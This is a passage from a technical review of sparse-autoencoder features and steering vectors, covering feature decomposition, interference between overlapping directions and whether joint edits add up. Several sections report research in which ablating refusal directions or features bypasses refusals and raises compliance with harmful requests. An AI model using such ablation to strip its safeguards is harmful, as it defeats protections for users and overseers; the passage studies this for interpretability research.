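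The cost is that the SAE's errors enter twice. If e⁺ and e⁻ are the average reconstruction errors on the two sets of prompts, and Δz is the difference between the average codes, then

v = DΔz + (e⁺ − e⁻)

Averaging shrinks random errors, but an error that occurs mainly on one set of prompts remains in v and has no feature label. Conmy and Nanda had already tested a vector of this kind for weddings, using a single pair of prompts. It steered notably worse than the original vector at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high strengths.

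A larger test used the refusal direction, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) decomposed this direction in a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using 64 pairs of instructions. They trained two SAEs with identical settings, one on web text and one on chat conversations, and used each to compute the difference between the codes for harmful and harmless instructions.

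The chat SAE gave a clear description. Its two largest coefficients, 1.55 and 0.92, belonged to features active at the end of harmful requests, and the third, −0.79, belonged to one active at the end of harmless requests. The web-text SAE's third feature was also one for harmless requests, with a coefficient of −0.84. But its first feature was often active at the end of the assistant's answers, and its second on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

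Kissane and colleagues also refitted the coefficients of the top features to the refusal direction, and needed more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to approximate it better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. Removing that chat feature's direction from the model's activations bypassed refusals slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself.

Both SAEs decompose the same vector in the same model, so the number of features in an edit depends on the dictionary as well as the edit. A long list of features may only mean that the dictionary lacks a direction for the relevant concept. However, Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each dataset, so some of the difference could come from the random seed.

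### Using features to improve the vector

Other methods use SAE features to build a better steering vector, without trying to describe the original one completely. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) encode the positive and negative examples and score each feature by how well it separates the two groups. They multiply the coefficients of the best-scoring features by a factor of 10 to 100, decode the result, and add back the reconstruction error. Then they compute the steering vector from these altered activations.

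If they use the difference between the averages, the new vector is

v′ = v + (s − 1) × (sum of Δz_i D_i over the selected features)

This calculation uses the encoder only on ordinary activations and allows negative differences, so it avoids both of the encoder's failures. But the method adds to the original vector without removing any of it, so the supposed noise remains and only becomes relatively smaller. The selected features describe only the added part.

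On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the success rate of difference vectors for six concepts, by amounts ranging from 2 percentage points for corrigibility (28% to 30%) to 16 for political speech (20% to 36%). The smaller gains are weak evidence, because 2 points is a single prompt out of the 50 tested per concept, and Zhao and colleagues tried up to 35 combinations of s and the number of selected features. As a check, they amplified the features they had not selected. This usually made steering worse, but not always, which they attribute partly to the selection having missed some relevant features.

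*Disentangling Steering Vectors* trains a small SAE with 16 features, about four of which are active at a time. The SAE is trained on the differences between each activation from the positive examples and the most similar activation from the negative examples, so difference vectors are no longer unfamiliar inputs. Its feature activations cannot be negative, but it can learn a separate direction for each end of a contrast.

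The paper applied this to an "unsafe" vector, the difference between activations on unsafe and safe answers. In all four combinations of model and layer it tested, the SAE yielded at least one direction that made the model refuse or withhold details. Projecting such a direction out of the unsafe vector should therefore make the model comply more often. In the middle layers, a score for compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.057 to 0.352 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.014 to 0.084 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the later layers, the increases were much smaller, from 0.020 to 0.046 for Qwen and from 0.006 to 0.008 for Llama. The prediction based on the labels thus held in the middle layers, though the paper removed only one direction at a time.

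The table compares the methods that produce a feature list with the two that mainly produce a better vector.

| Method | Encoder bias | Lowered features | How it chooses between overlapping features | Features and steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the vector | Distorts the list | Missing | Encoder's reading of the vector | About 100 in Phi-3 Mini; effect much weaker |
| Gradient pursuit | Removed | Missing in Smith's version | Dot product with the remainder | 5 or 20 in Gemma 1 2B; effect not preserved |
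| Signed search | Removed | Included | Fit to the vector and length of the list | 20 in LLaVA-NeXT; similar effect |
| Task vector cleaning | Reduced by tuning | Not recovered | Effect on the task | 50–80% fewer; effect kept or improved |
| Code subtraction | Avoided | Included | Encoder's readings of the prompts | Depends on the SAE's training data; mixed results for weddings |
| Amplifying selected features | Avoided | Included | Separation of the two sets of examples | Original vector kept; success up 2 to 16 points |
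| SAE trained on differences | Avoided | Can have their own directions | Encoder's reading of each difference | 16 in total; removing one direction had the predicted effect in middle layers |

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even if a method had none of the encoder's faults and always found the best feature list for a given vector, its lists could still be a poor guide to how steering works, because quite different vectors can have the same effect. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared three refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3.2 3B. One was the usual difference between averages. They trained another to make refusals more probable and the third to make the model prefer refusals to compliant answers. The vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, so accurate feature lists for them would have to differ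 considerably.

Cheng and colleagues then looked for the connections between later attention heads and layers that carry the effect. About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of it, while random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%. The sets for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a set found with one vector also worked for the others. The three vectors therefore seem to act through largely the same parts of the model, although the same connections could still carry different information for each vector. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in behaviour. Different kinds of refusal had different directions, but steering along any of them increased refusals to a similar degree, including on harmless prompts.

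Cheng and colleagues also shortened their vectors without using an SAE. They could set 85–96% of a vector's raw entries to zero and keep most of its effect. In Gemma 2 2B, that leaves between about 90 and 350 of 2,304 entries, none of which has a label. If a short list of SAE features still steers the model, that is therefore weak evidence that they are the right features. Rajaram and colleagues compared SAE features with individual neurons for their image vectors and found that neurons approximated the vectors less well. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a short feature list has captured something about the model or whether the vector contains more than steering requires.

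## How features written together disturb one another

Even when a researcher knows exactly which features an edit contains, the edit disturbs other features, because their directions overlap. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. Adding v = DΔz to an activation changes all m of these readings by

Dᵀv = DᵀDΔz = GΔz

where G, the Gram matrix, is again the table of dot products between directions. If all the directions were perpendicular, each reading would change by exactly the listed amount. Subtracting the list leaves the unwanted part:

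(G − I)Δz

Here I is the identity matrix. For feature i, the unwanted part is the sum of (D_i·D_j)Δz_j over all other features j.

In the earlier example with "capital city" at 0°, "Paris" at 60° and "France" at 120°, raising "Paris" by 1 changes the readings by (1/2, 1, 1/2). The intended change was (0, 1, 0), so the unwanted part is (1/2, 0, 1/2). Raising "capital city" and "France" by 1 each adds the same vector and so changes the readings by the same amounts, but the intended change is then (1, 0, 1) and the unwanted part is (−1/2, 1, −1/2). Which part of the change counts as unwanted therefore depends on how the edit is described, although the total change does not.

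### Growth with the number of features

Suppose an edit raises k features by 1 each, and let c₁, …, c_k be their cosines with some feature outside the list. The squared change in that feature's reading is

(c₁ + … + c_k)² = (sum of the c_j²) + (sum of c_j c_l over all ordered pairs j ≠ l)

If the signs of the cosines are unrelated, the products in the second sum average out to zero. The remaining sum grows linearly with k and averages k/d for random directions. The typical change in the reading is the square root of this, so in 2,304 dimensions it is about 0.02 if the edit raises one feature, 0.13 if it raises 40, and 0.47 if it raises 500. With 500 features raised, thousands of unlisted features change by nearly half as much as the listed ones were meant to.

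If the cosines all equal c, the squared change is k²c², so 500 features with a cosine of 0.02 change the reading by 10. Even a slight tendency towards one sign matters in a long list. With independent cosines of mean c̄ and standard deviation s, the expected squared change is

k²c̄² + ks²

Suppose s is 0.021, the value for random directions, and the mean cosine is about a tenth of that, 0.002. Compared with a mean of zero, this increases the squared interference of a 40-feature edit by about a third and makes that of a 500-feature edit more than five times as large. When an edit lowers some features, the relevant sign is that of each cosine multiplied by its coefficient.

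There is also a simple formula for the total over the whole dictionary if the directions are spread evenly over the space, as random ones nearly are. In that case DDᵀ = (m/d)I, so G² = (m/d)G, and

‖(G − I)Δz‖² = (m/d − 2)‖v‖² + ‖Δz‖²

With m = 16,384 and d = 2,304, writing one feature causes a total squared disturbance of 6.1. Writing 500 nearly perpendicular features causes about 3,060. If every pair of those 500 instead had a cosine of 0.05, the squared length of v would rise from 500 to about 13,000, and the disturbance to about 67,000. A researcher can get a quick warning of this extra disturbance by comparing the squared length of v with the sum of the squared coefficients.

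### Other ways of reading features

Dot products with the columns of D are not the only possible readings. An SAE's encoder uses its own directions, and later layers of the model use theirs. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, consider any set of m linear readings, scaled so that writing a feature by 1 raises its own reading by 1. They prove that the average squared effect on the other readings is at least

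(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

which is the square of the Welch bound and follows from a similar argument. Because the limit applies to the average, an encoder can remove the interference between particular pairs of features by accepting more between others.

Borobia and colleagues also computed the lowest average that any linear readings could achieve for 40 released matrices, of which 24 were SAE dictionaries and the rest were output matrices from a language model's own layers. All 40 exceeded the limit by 0.6% to 20%, while random directions came within 0.05% of it. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model exceeded it by less than 0.7%, so most of the excess seems to come from what the trained model had learned. The average over a whole dictionary is therefore only slightly worse than for random directions, though it can hide small groups of features that overlap strongly.

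*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features as directions from letting the next layer read them linearly. It proves a gap between linear recovery and ordinary compressed sensing, which allows non-linear methods.

### A bound for changing one feature

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf derive a bound on how much interference can change a model's output. They compare two outputs. The ideal output is softmax(Az), where z is the true code, A is a fixed matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The model receives only the activation Dz and reads it with dot products, so its output is softmax(AGz). They then raise one feature's coefficient by t in both cases. Averaged over the choice of feature, the expected squared distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most

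½‖A‖² × [average of ‖(G − I)z‖² + t²(m − 1)q]

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and q is the average squared cosine between two different feature directions. Interference among the features already present contributes the first term in the brackets, and the edit contributes the second.

The theorem assumes that activations are exact sums of unit-length feature directions and that the scores depend linearly on the readings, but in a real model several non-linear layers usually lie between an edit and the output. The theorem also covers only one changed feature, but the same proof works for several if ‖(G − I)Δz‖² replaces t²(m − 1)q. The bound for a dense edit then grows linearly or up to quadratically in k, as just derived.

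A simpler version assumes that K randomly chosen features are active, with independent coefficients of mean zero and variance σ²:

½‖A‖²(m − 1)q(Kσ² + t²)

SAE coefficients are never negative, so active ones cannot have mean zero. The bound is also loose. The Welch limit makes (m − 1)q at least 27 for the Gemma SAE in their experiments, where the researchers set the new feature's coefficient t to 200. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities is at most 2, so at that value of t the bound is informative only if ‖A‖ is below about 0.002. The bound is a reason to expect that less overlap will help, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much. In a simulation with 12 features in 8 dimensions, less overlap did reduce the mismatch, but the bound was again loose.

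### Retraining a dictionary to reduce overlap

Miller and colleagues then tested whether reducing overlap makes edits cleaner. They started from an SAE with 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further on mathematics problems, with 20 active features per token. The training loss included a penalty equal to λ times the sum of squared dot products between the directions of 1,024 features, chosen at random at each step. They used four values of λ, including zero. After training, they froze each dictionary, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, and adapted the model's attention weights and the SAE's encoder to work with it. The later layers received only the SAE's output.

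For the main test, they found 12 features for male first names and took 30 school-level word problems. In each problem, they switched off the feature for the original name and switched on the feature for one of the other 11 names, giving 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 items. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without a penalty and in 74.9% with the strictest penalty, and this share rose with each increase in λ. Mathematical accuracy did not differ significantly between the models.

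In one further example they replaced "Mike" with a feature for aquariums. The model wrote about "Aquaman" instead and still solved the problem correctly.

They also measured how much else had changed, and repeated the test with animals and locations. Text overlap (ROUGE-L recall) is the share of the original output that remains, in the same order, after the edit. Feature divergence (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the use of the SAE's features differs between the two outputs. A cleaner edit has higher overlap and lower divergence.

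| Penalty λ | Text overlap: names | Animals | Locations | Feature divergence: names | Animals | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.761 | 0.898 | 0.222 | 0.259 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.894 | 0.254 | 0.243 | 0.246 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.797 | 0.871 | 0.235 | 0.229 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.819 | 0.894 | 0.214 | 0.246 | 0.182 |

For names, the strictest penalty gave slightly better results than no penalty on both measures. The two middle penalties gave worse results than no penalty, even though they also reduced overlap between directions and made the new name appear more often. The link between less overlap and less disturbance is therefore weaker than the name results alone suggest.

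The gain at the strictest penalty may have other causes. The SAE trained with that penalty used only about two-thirds as many features as the unpenalised one, so the inserted feature had fewer others to interfere with. The gain could also reflect differences between training runs, which the confidence intervals do not cover because there was only one trained model per penalty and the intervals come from resampling the test items. However, a smaller repeat on Llama 3.2 1B supports the main result. The new name again appeared more often as the penalty increased, and the two strictest penalties also removed the old name more reliably.

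The accuracy results are weaker evidence about interference because, as Miller and colleagues note, changing a name doesn't affect the arithmetic. Accuracy also stayed between 60% and 66% whether they set the new coefficient to 10 or to 500.

The experiment also changed the model to fit the dictionary. It shows that a model can work with a less overlapping dictionary and that swaps may then be cleaner. It doesn't show that penalising overlap in an SAE's dictionary would make edits cleaner in the original Gemma, whose later layers were trained on different activations. Each swap also involved only two features.

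### A proposed threshold for collapse

Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, makes a stronger claim about dense edits: beyond a critical ratio of written features to dimensions, a combination of features collapses into spurious activations. By this definition, a set of features can be combined safely if some non-negative combination of their directions gives every other feature a reading of zero or less. Write γ = k/d for the density of the edit and R = m/d for the overcompleteness of the dictionary. For random directions, Zhou's threshold is the solution of

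√γ + √(2(R − γ) log(1/Δ)) = 1

where Δ is a safety margin with 1/Δ ≈ e(R − γ)/√(2π).

This equation has no solution for a typical SAE. For example, 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions give R = 7.1, and the left side is then at least 5.4 for every γ between 0 and 1. A solution exists only if the dictionary has fewer than about 1.9 times as many features as dimensions. The version in Zhou's appendix divides e by R − γ inside the logarithm instead of multiplying the two. At R = 7.1 the logarithm is then negative and the square root is not a real number, so that version has no solution either.

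The definition of safety is too strict. If a non-zero vector gives every inactive feature a reading of zero or less, the inactive directions all lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. By Wendel's theorem, the probability that N random directions in d dimensions all lie on one side of such a hyperplane equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This is one half at N = 2d and falls rapidly as N grows. With 40 active features and 16,344 inactive ones in 2,304 dimensions, the probability is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Even writing a single feature would count as collapse under this definition, because it gives about half of the others a positive reading.

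Zhou also describes a "ratchet" that is supposed to make interference build up. Unwanted readings are positive about as often as negative, so they average to zero. A ReLU replaces the negative readings with zero, which leaves a positive average of about 0.4 times the standard deviation before the ReLU. This is correct, and it could matter for a layer that adds up many such readings. But for random directions, the standard deviation and the average grow only with √k, far more slowly than the exponential growth Zhou describes. Zhou also argues that random variation in how two groups of features align raises this average, because the average is a convex function of alignment. The proof has the wrong sign in the second derivative. The average is proportional to a square root, which is concave wherever the variance is positive, so the variation lowers the average.

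### What an activation threshold changes

Encoders usually ignore small readings, so a more realistic requirement is that every inactive feature stays below some threshold β. Suppose an edit adds k random directions with coefficient a. The unwanted readings are then roughly normal with standard deviation a√(k/d), and the largest of m such readings is about a√(2k log m / d). This stays below β if

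k < dβ² / (2a² log m)

For β = a/2, the condition becomes d > 8k log m. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives essentially the same condition for reading a sum of k random directions with a threshold. In the running example, this condition allows about 30 features.

Beyond that limit, spurious activations appear gradually. The table gives the expected number of inactive features above β = a/2 for random directions, counting only interference from the edit itself.

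| Features written | Standard deviation of unwanted readings, as a multiple of a | Expected spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 130 |
| 500 | 0.47 | 2,250 |

With a threshold, a researcher can therefore combine some features safely, but no single critical density applies to all edits, because the limit depends on β/a as well as on d and m. Doubling every coefficient while β stays fixed cuts the number of features allowed to a quarter. A threshold also helps to establish only which features are present, not their exact sizes, because the readings above it still contain interference.

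Zhou tested the theory on features for CLEVR, a set of synthetic images of coloured objects. The SAE had 32,768 features for the 4,096-dimensional activations of the vision-language model Qwen-VL-Chat, and Zhou selected about 500 that represented attributes such as "red" and "cylinder". In each trial, Zhou summed a random subset of these, with coefficients between 0.8 and 1.2, and measured the energy of the other features relative to the length of the sum. Zhou counted a trial as a collapse if this ratio exceeded 0.1.

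With only 500 features to choose from, k/d could not exceed 0.12, so the data cannot show what happens at higher densities. A cut-off of 0.1 would also register a collapse even if the energy rose smoothly. Zhou reports that the CLEVR features collapsed slightly earlier than the theory predicted for random directions. But the equation has no solution at this dictionary's R of 8, so it is unclear which prediction Zhou compared the data with.

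Features in the same category, such as colours, had measured cosines of about 0.15 in absolute value, roughly ten times what is typical for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If these cosines are all positive, adding 1 to each of seven colour features raises the reading of an eighth by about 1.05, as much as adding 1 to it directly. Editing related features together can therefore cause serious interference even when the edit changes only a small fraction of the dictionary.

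### Features that are active together

Whether an overlap matters in ordinary activations also depends on how often the two features occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference of a pair as

I_ij = (D_i·D_j) × (frequency with which both are active) × (average of z_i z_j when both are active)

The three factors form the pair's interference profile. Two directions with a cosine of 0.8 have no effective interference if their features are never active together. The profile also distinguishes a pair that is often active together at low strength from a pair that is rarely active together but strong when it is, even though both can have the same I_ij.

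The sum of these terms over all pairs is the part of the reconstruction's average squared length that comes from overlap between features. Positive terms lengthen the reconstruction and negative terms shorten it. Costa and Tolooshams call these terms constructive and destructive, but neither label means that the overlap helps or harms the model.

They also show that an encoder can tolerate overlap between directions. If E_i is the encoder's row for feature i, increasing feature j by 1 changes the encoder's reading of feature i by E_i·D_j, which can be close to zero even if D_i·D_j is not. The unwanted part of the encoder's readings, before its threshold, is therefore (ED − I)Δz instead of (G − I)Δz. If an encoder has no bias and must use the decoder's unit-length directions, it can avoid interference only if features that are active together have nearly perpendicular directions. A bias can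 subtract the average interference a feature receives, and rescaling a row can also compensate for it on average. An encoder with separate directions can make each row nearly perpendicular to the directions of features that often occur with that row's feature.

Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on four families of SAE for Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 features and about 40 active at a time. In SAEs whose encoder and decoder shared directions, overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training, while effective interference fell from its peak. In SAEs with separate encoder directions, features that were often and strongly active together tended to have positive cosines between their dictionary directions, but their effects on each other's encoder readings stayed near zero. The magnitudes of the constructive and destructive terms totaled about 40–50% of the reconstruction's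 squared length, and their net contribution was about 15–25%.

This adjustment may not carry over to a dense edit, which can combine features that rarely occur together in text, so training gave the encoder little pressure to separate them. Later layers also apply their own weights to the edited activation, regardless of the encoder's output.

Mild positive overlap between features also matters more when an edit changes more of them. If a code has 40 equal coefficients and overlap contributes a net 15–25% of the squared length, the average cosine between active features is only 0.005 to 0.009. At the same average cosine, an edit that raises 500 features equally would have about 3.3 to 5.3 times the squared length it would have if the features were perpendicular. The total disturbance would grow by a similar factor if the dictionary is evenly spread.

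Single-feature edits also show that the angles between directions are not enough to predict interference. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added 300 features one at a time, with coefficient 1, in each of four models. For each edit, Duan counted the features in a later layer that changed by more than 0.05, then tried to predict these counts from statistics available before steering. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured counts. The broader set of statistics also includes how often features are active, which features are active together and how the direction directly affects the output scores, but leaves out activation strength.

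| Model | Geometry alone | Broader set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.512 | 0.556 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.087 | 0.613 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.329 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.540 | 0.631 |

In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor was how closely a feature's nearest neighbours crowded its direction. In Pythia and Llama, it was the size of the direction's direct effect on the output scores. The predictions can help a researcher choose features. Among Llama features that Duan had not used for fitting, those predicted to have the cleanest effects changed about a quarter fewer later features per unit of effect on the output than those predicted to have the messiest.

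## Whether the joint effect of several features can be predicted from their single effects

The joint effect of several features can be predictable even when their directions overlap. In the earlier example in the plane, raising "capital city" or "France" alone adds 1/2 to the reading of "Paris", and raising both adds 1. Effects would always add up like this if everything the model computed afterwards were linear in the activation, because each feature's measured effect already includes its interference. They can fail to add up only when later layers are non-linear, so researchers have to measure additivity in the model's behaviour.

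### The additivity residual

Ma and colleagues tested additivity by removing features that were already active. For each prompt, they took the 16 features with the largest coefficients at one layer and token position. They kept a random subset S, subtracted the contributions of the others, ran the remaining layers and recorded one number, g(S). For subject–verb agreement, this number shows how strongly the model prefers the correct form of the verb. An additive model predicts it as

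a(S) = θ₀ + (sum of θ_i over the features i in S)

The additivity residual is the share of the variation in g that the best additive model leaves unexplained:

[average of (g(S) − a(S))²] / [average of (g(S) − ḡ)²]

Here ḡ is the average of g, and all averages weight every subset equally. Two features, A and B, have only four subsets, so the residual is easy to compute. The table shows four possible patterns.

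| Neither kept | Only A | Only B | Both | Additivity residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the best additive model predicts −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75, so each prediction is off by 0.25. The average squared error is 0.0625, and dividing it by the variance of g, 1.19, gives a residual of 0.05. The residual is this small even though the two features together have an effect of 3, which is 50% more than the sum of their separate effects. This is because the model's coefficient for A is 1.5, the average of A's effect without B (1) and with B (2).

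A small residual therefore means that features' average effects, measured while other features vary, predict their joint effect well, but it doesn't guarantee that effects measured one at a time sum to the joint effect. A researcher who tested A and B separately would predict a joint effect of 2 and observe 3.

### Removing active features

Ma and colleagues studied six behaviours in each of three models, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Median residuals over 1,000 prompts ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so the additive model typically explained more than 90% of the variation in all 18 settings. These results come from fairly late layers. Residuals were higher at early layers in eight of nine comparisons, probably in part because more non-linear computation follows them. In Mistral's name copying, for example, the residual was 0.177 at layer 8 and 0.020 at layer 24.

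They then added a term for each of the 120 pairs of features. They fitted the models with and without these terms to 256 subsets per prompt and predicted the responses to 128 others. Adding the pair terms raised the average rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and measured responses, from 0.9782 to 0.9959, with improvements in all 18 settings. Replacing the pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms gave worse predictions in every setting, so the improvement didn't come merely from having more coefficients.

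But the pairwise model needs a lot of data. When fitted on 160 subsets instead of 256, it ranked subsets better than the additive model did in only nine of the 18 settings. An edit with 500 features has 124,750 pairs, so an ordinary least-squares fit would need more than 125,000 runs per prompt. A researcher could use fewer only by assuming something about the interactions, such as that most of them are zero.

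Additivity also depends on the size of the edit. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. This is expected if the model responds smoothly to small edits, because single effects then grow in proportion to the edit and interactions between pairs grow with its square. The residual compares squared quantities, so halving the edit should cut it to about a quarter, and doubling the edit should roughly quadruple it. An additive description that works at ordinary strengths may therefore fail under strong steering.

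An SAE's reconstruction quality is a poor predictor of how additive its features are. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma 3 1B and counted how often the additive model wrongly predicted whether removing a subset of features would raise or lower the response. Across prompts, this count had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with the additivity residual and −0.11 to −0.01 with reconstruction error. The residual had some advantage in this comparison, because both it and the error count measure how well the same kind of additive model fits.

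### The rotation test

The response might be additive for any set of directions that spans the same part of activation space as the 16 features. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. If the columns of C are the original contributions, the mixtures are the columns of CQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix that leaves the all-ones vector unchanged. The mixtures span the same subspace as the originals, and their sum and the total of their squared lengths are also the same. Removing a random half of the mixtures therefore changes the activation by the same squared distance, on average, as removing a random half of the originals.

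The table gives the median residual for the SAE features, followed by that for the mixtures.

| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.041 / 0.083 | 0.023 / 0.058 | 0.059 / 0.166 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.033 / 0.076 | 0.022 / 0.120 | 0.019 / 0.070 |
| Choosing a pronoun | 0.039 / 0.081 | 0.024 / 0.141 | 0.109 / 0.149 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.056 / 0.094 | 0.055 / 0.133 | 0.080 / 0.138 |
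| Identifying an indirect object | 0.021 / 0.024 | 0.016 / 0.038 | 0.049 / 0.079 |
| Comparing numbers | 0.022 / 0.032 | 0.065 / 0.066 | 0.063 / 0.178 |

The SAE features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings. The relative gap was largest for pronouns and subject–verb agreement in Mistral, where the mixtures' residual was more than five times as high (0.1196 against 0.0218 for agreement). The gap was negligible for comparing numbers in Mistral, where the SAE features did better than the typical mixture on only 54 of 100 prompts.

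When all 16 contributions stay in place, the SAE features and the mixtures describe the same activation exactly, so geometry alone gives no reason to prefer either description. The two differ in which partial edits count as units, and the model's responses to those edits are easier to predict when the units are SAE features. The effects of partial edits can therefore favour one description even when many others fit the vector equally well.

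The advantage may come from the uneven lengths of the contributions, though, rather than from SAE features matching units the model uses. Suppose one of the 16 contributions is much longer than the rest and the response depends non-linearly on how much of it is present. As a single SAE feature, it is either fully present or absent, and an additive model can fit any two values exactly. Random mixing spreads it over many units, so different subsets leave different amounts of it in the activation, and the non-linearity shows up as interactions between units. Comparing the SAE features with other sets of directions whose lengths are just as uneven would help to tell these explanations apart.

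Random mixtures are also a weak baseline, because a researcher who doubts a feature list usually has another plausible list in mind, perhaps from an SAE trained with a different seed. Running the same test on both lists would show whether one predicts partial edits better.

### Steering with several features at once

The main experiments removed features that the prompt had already activated, at one token position. A dense edit may add hundreds of features that the prompt never activated. Ma and colleagues came closer to that case by testing 16 steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had selected these directions because they correlated with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,400 questions under 1,024 combinations of the directions, using half of the combinations for fitting and half for testing.

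The additive model did much worse here, with a rank fidelity of 0.5874 and 64% of the variation unexplained. Adding pair terms raised rank fidelity to 0.7790 and lowered the unexplained share to 39%. In separate analyses of the 14 subject areas, pair terms improved rank fidelity in ten and reduced it in four. It rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry and fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law.

The drop may have other causes besides writing features from outside. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so it moves in steps, whereas a difference between two scores can change smoothly. Each direction was also added at a different layer, between layers 12 and 30, so later directions were added to activations that earlier ones had already changed. Because the 16 directions never formed a single vector, this intervention differs in kind from adding a dense vector at one layer.

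The residual also tended to grow with the number of features. In a smaller version of the steering experiment, it rose from 0.26 with 6 features to 0.79 with 20, though not steadily. For three behaviours in Gemma 3 1B, removing active features gave residuals of 0.02 to 0.06 with 6 features and 0.03 to 0.09 with 20. These trends differ too much and cover too few features for us to extrapolate to 500.

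### Effects that appear only in combination

Some combinations have effects that tests of single features miss. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) lowered three Qwen3-1.7B features whose labels related to philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. Lowering just one of them by 500 left answers to unrelated requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, intact. When they lowered all three by 500, the model sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 outputs.

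Part of any such difference comes from the size of the edit, since the sum of the three directions is 1.9 times as long as one of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that raising all three features by 500 put philosophical vocabulary into 89% of answers to unrelated requests, while raising only the philosophy feature by 500 put it into none. But raising that feature alone by 1,000, which makes the edit about as long as the joint one, put it into 56%. The text was very repetitive under both the joint edit and the larger single edit.

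The size of the change doesn't explain the meaningless codes as easily. Random directions of about the same length produced them in 6 of 2,400 outputs, and five other sets of three features, matched for length and overlap, produced none in 360. Lowering the philosophy feature alone by 1,000 produced them in 1 of 90. The effect seems to depend on the particular combination, although only seven outputs showed it and four of those came from the recipe prompt. The other sets of three also damaged the outputs, mostly in other ways.

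Features can also be redundant, so that removing several has less effect than their single effects would predict. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed SAE features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. On average, the size of the joint effect was 0.74 times the sum of the sizes of the single effects for pairs and 0.59 times for triples, most of which came from the same biological pathway.

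This ratio can exaggerate redundancy because it ignores signs. If three features have effects of 1, 1 and −0.5 that add exactly, their joint effect is 1.5, but their absolute values sum to 2.5, so the ratio is 0.6. The features in each triple also came from three different layers. Removing an early feature may weaken a later one, so the single effects may count some of the same change twice.

*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that combining two useful sets of features reverses their benefit. In Qwen3-VL-8B, steering with one set raised test accuracy by 0.37 percentage points, while steering with the union of that set and another lowered it by 1.71. But to match the size of the edits, Zhou multiplied the coefficients by 2 for the single set and by 0.5 for the union. According to the paper's formula, this strengthens the features in the single set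 and weakens those in the union. The lower accuracy could come from weakening useful features, so it is weak evidence about whether the two sets can be combined.

Similarly, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that applying two contrastive vectors at once reduced the expression of the intended traits by at least 15% with every method tried, and that one trait often dominated. Overlap between the vectors may explain some of this. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If each vector has length 1, adding the first pair moves the activation by only 0.55 along each vector, compared with 1.46 for the second pair. A researcher can calculate these shifts before steering, so a weaker trait under joint steering is not by itself evidence that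 later layers combine effects non-linearly.

### Choosing features in groups

If neighbouring features have similar effects, it may be better to select them together. Liu and colleagues first added features in order of rank, increasing the number from 100 to 1,500. Steering success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. They also combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random draws worked better than the top 100, so a feature's individual score imperfectly predicted its value in a group.

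Neighbor integrated feature selection starts with high-ranked core features and adds the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to them. It multiplies each neighbor's coefficient by its similarity to the closest core feature. The method includes neighbors because an SAE may split one concept into several features, some of which score poorly even though they steer well.

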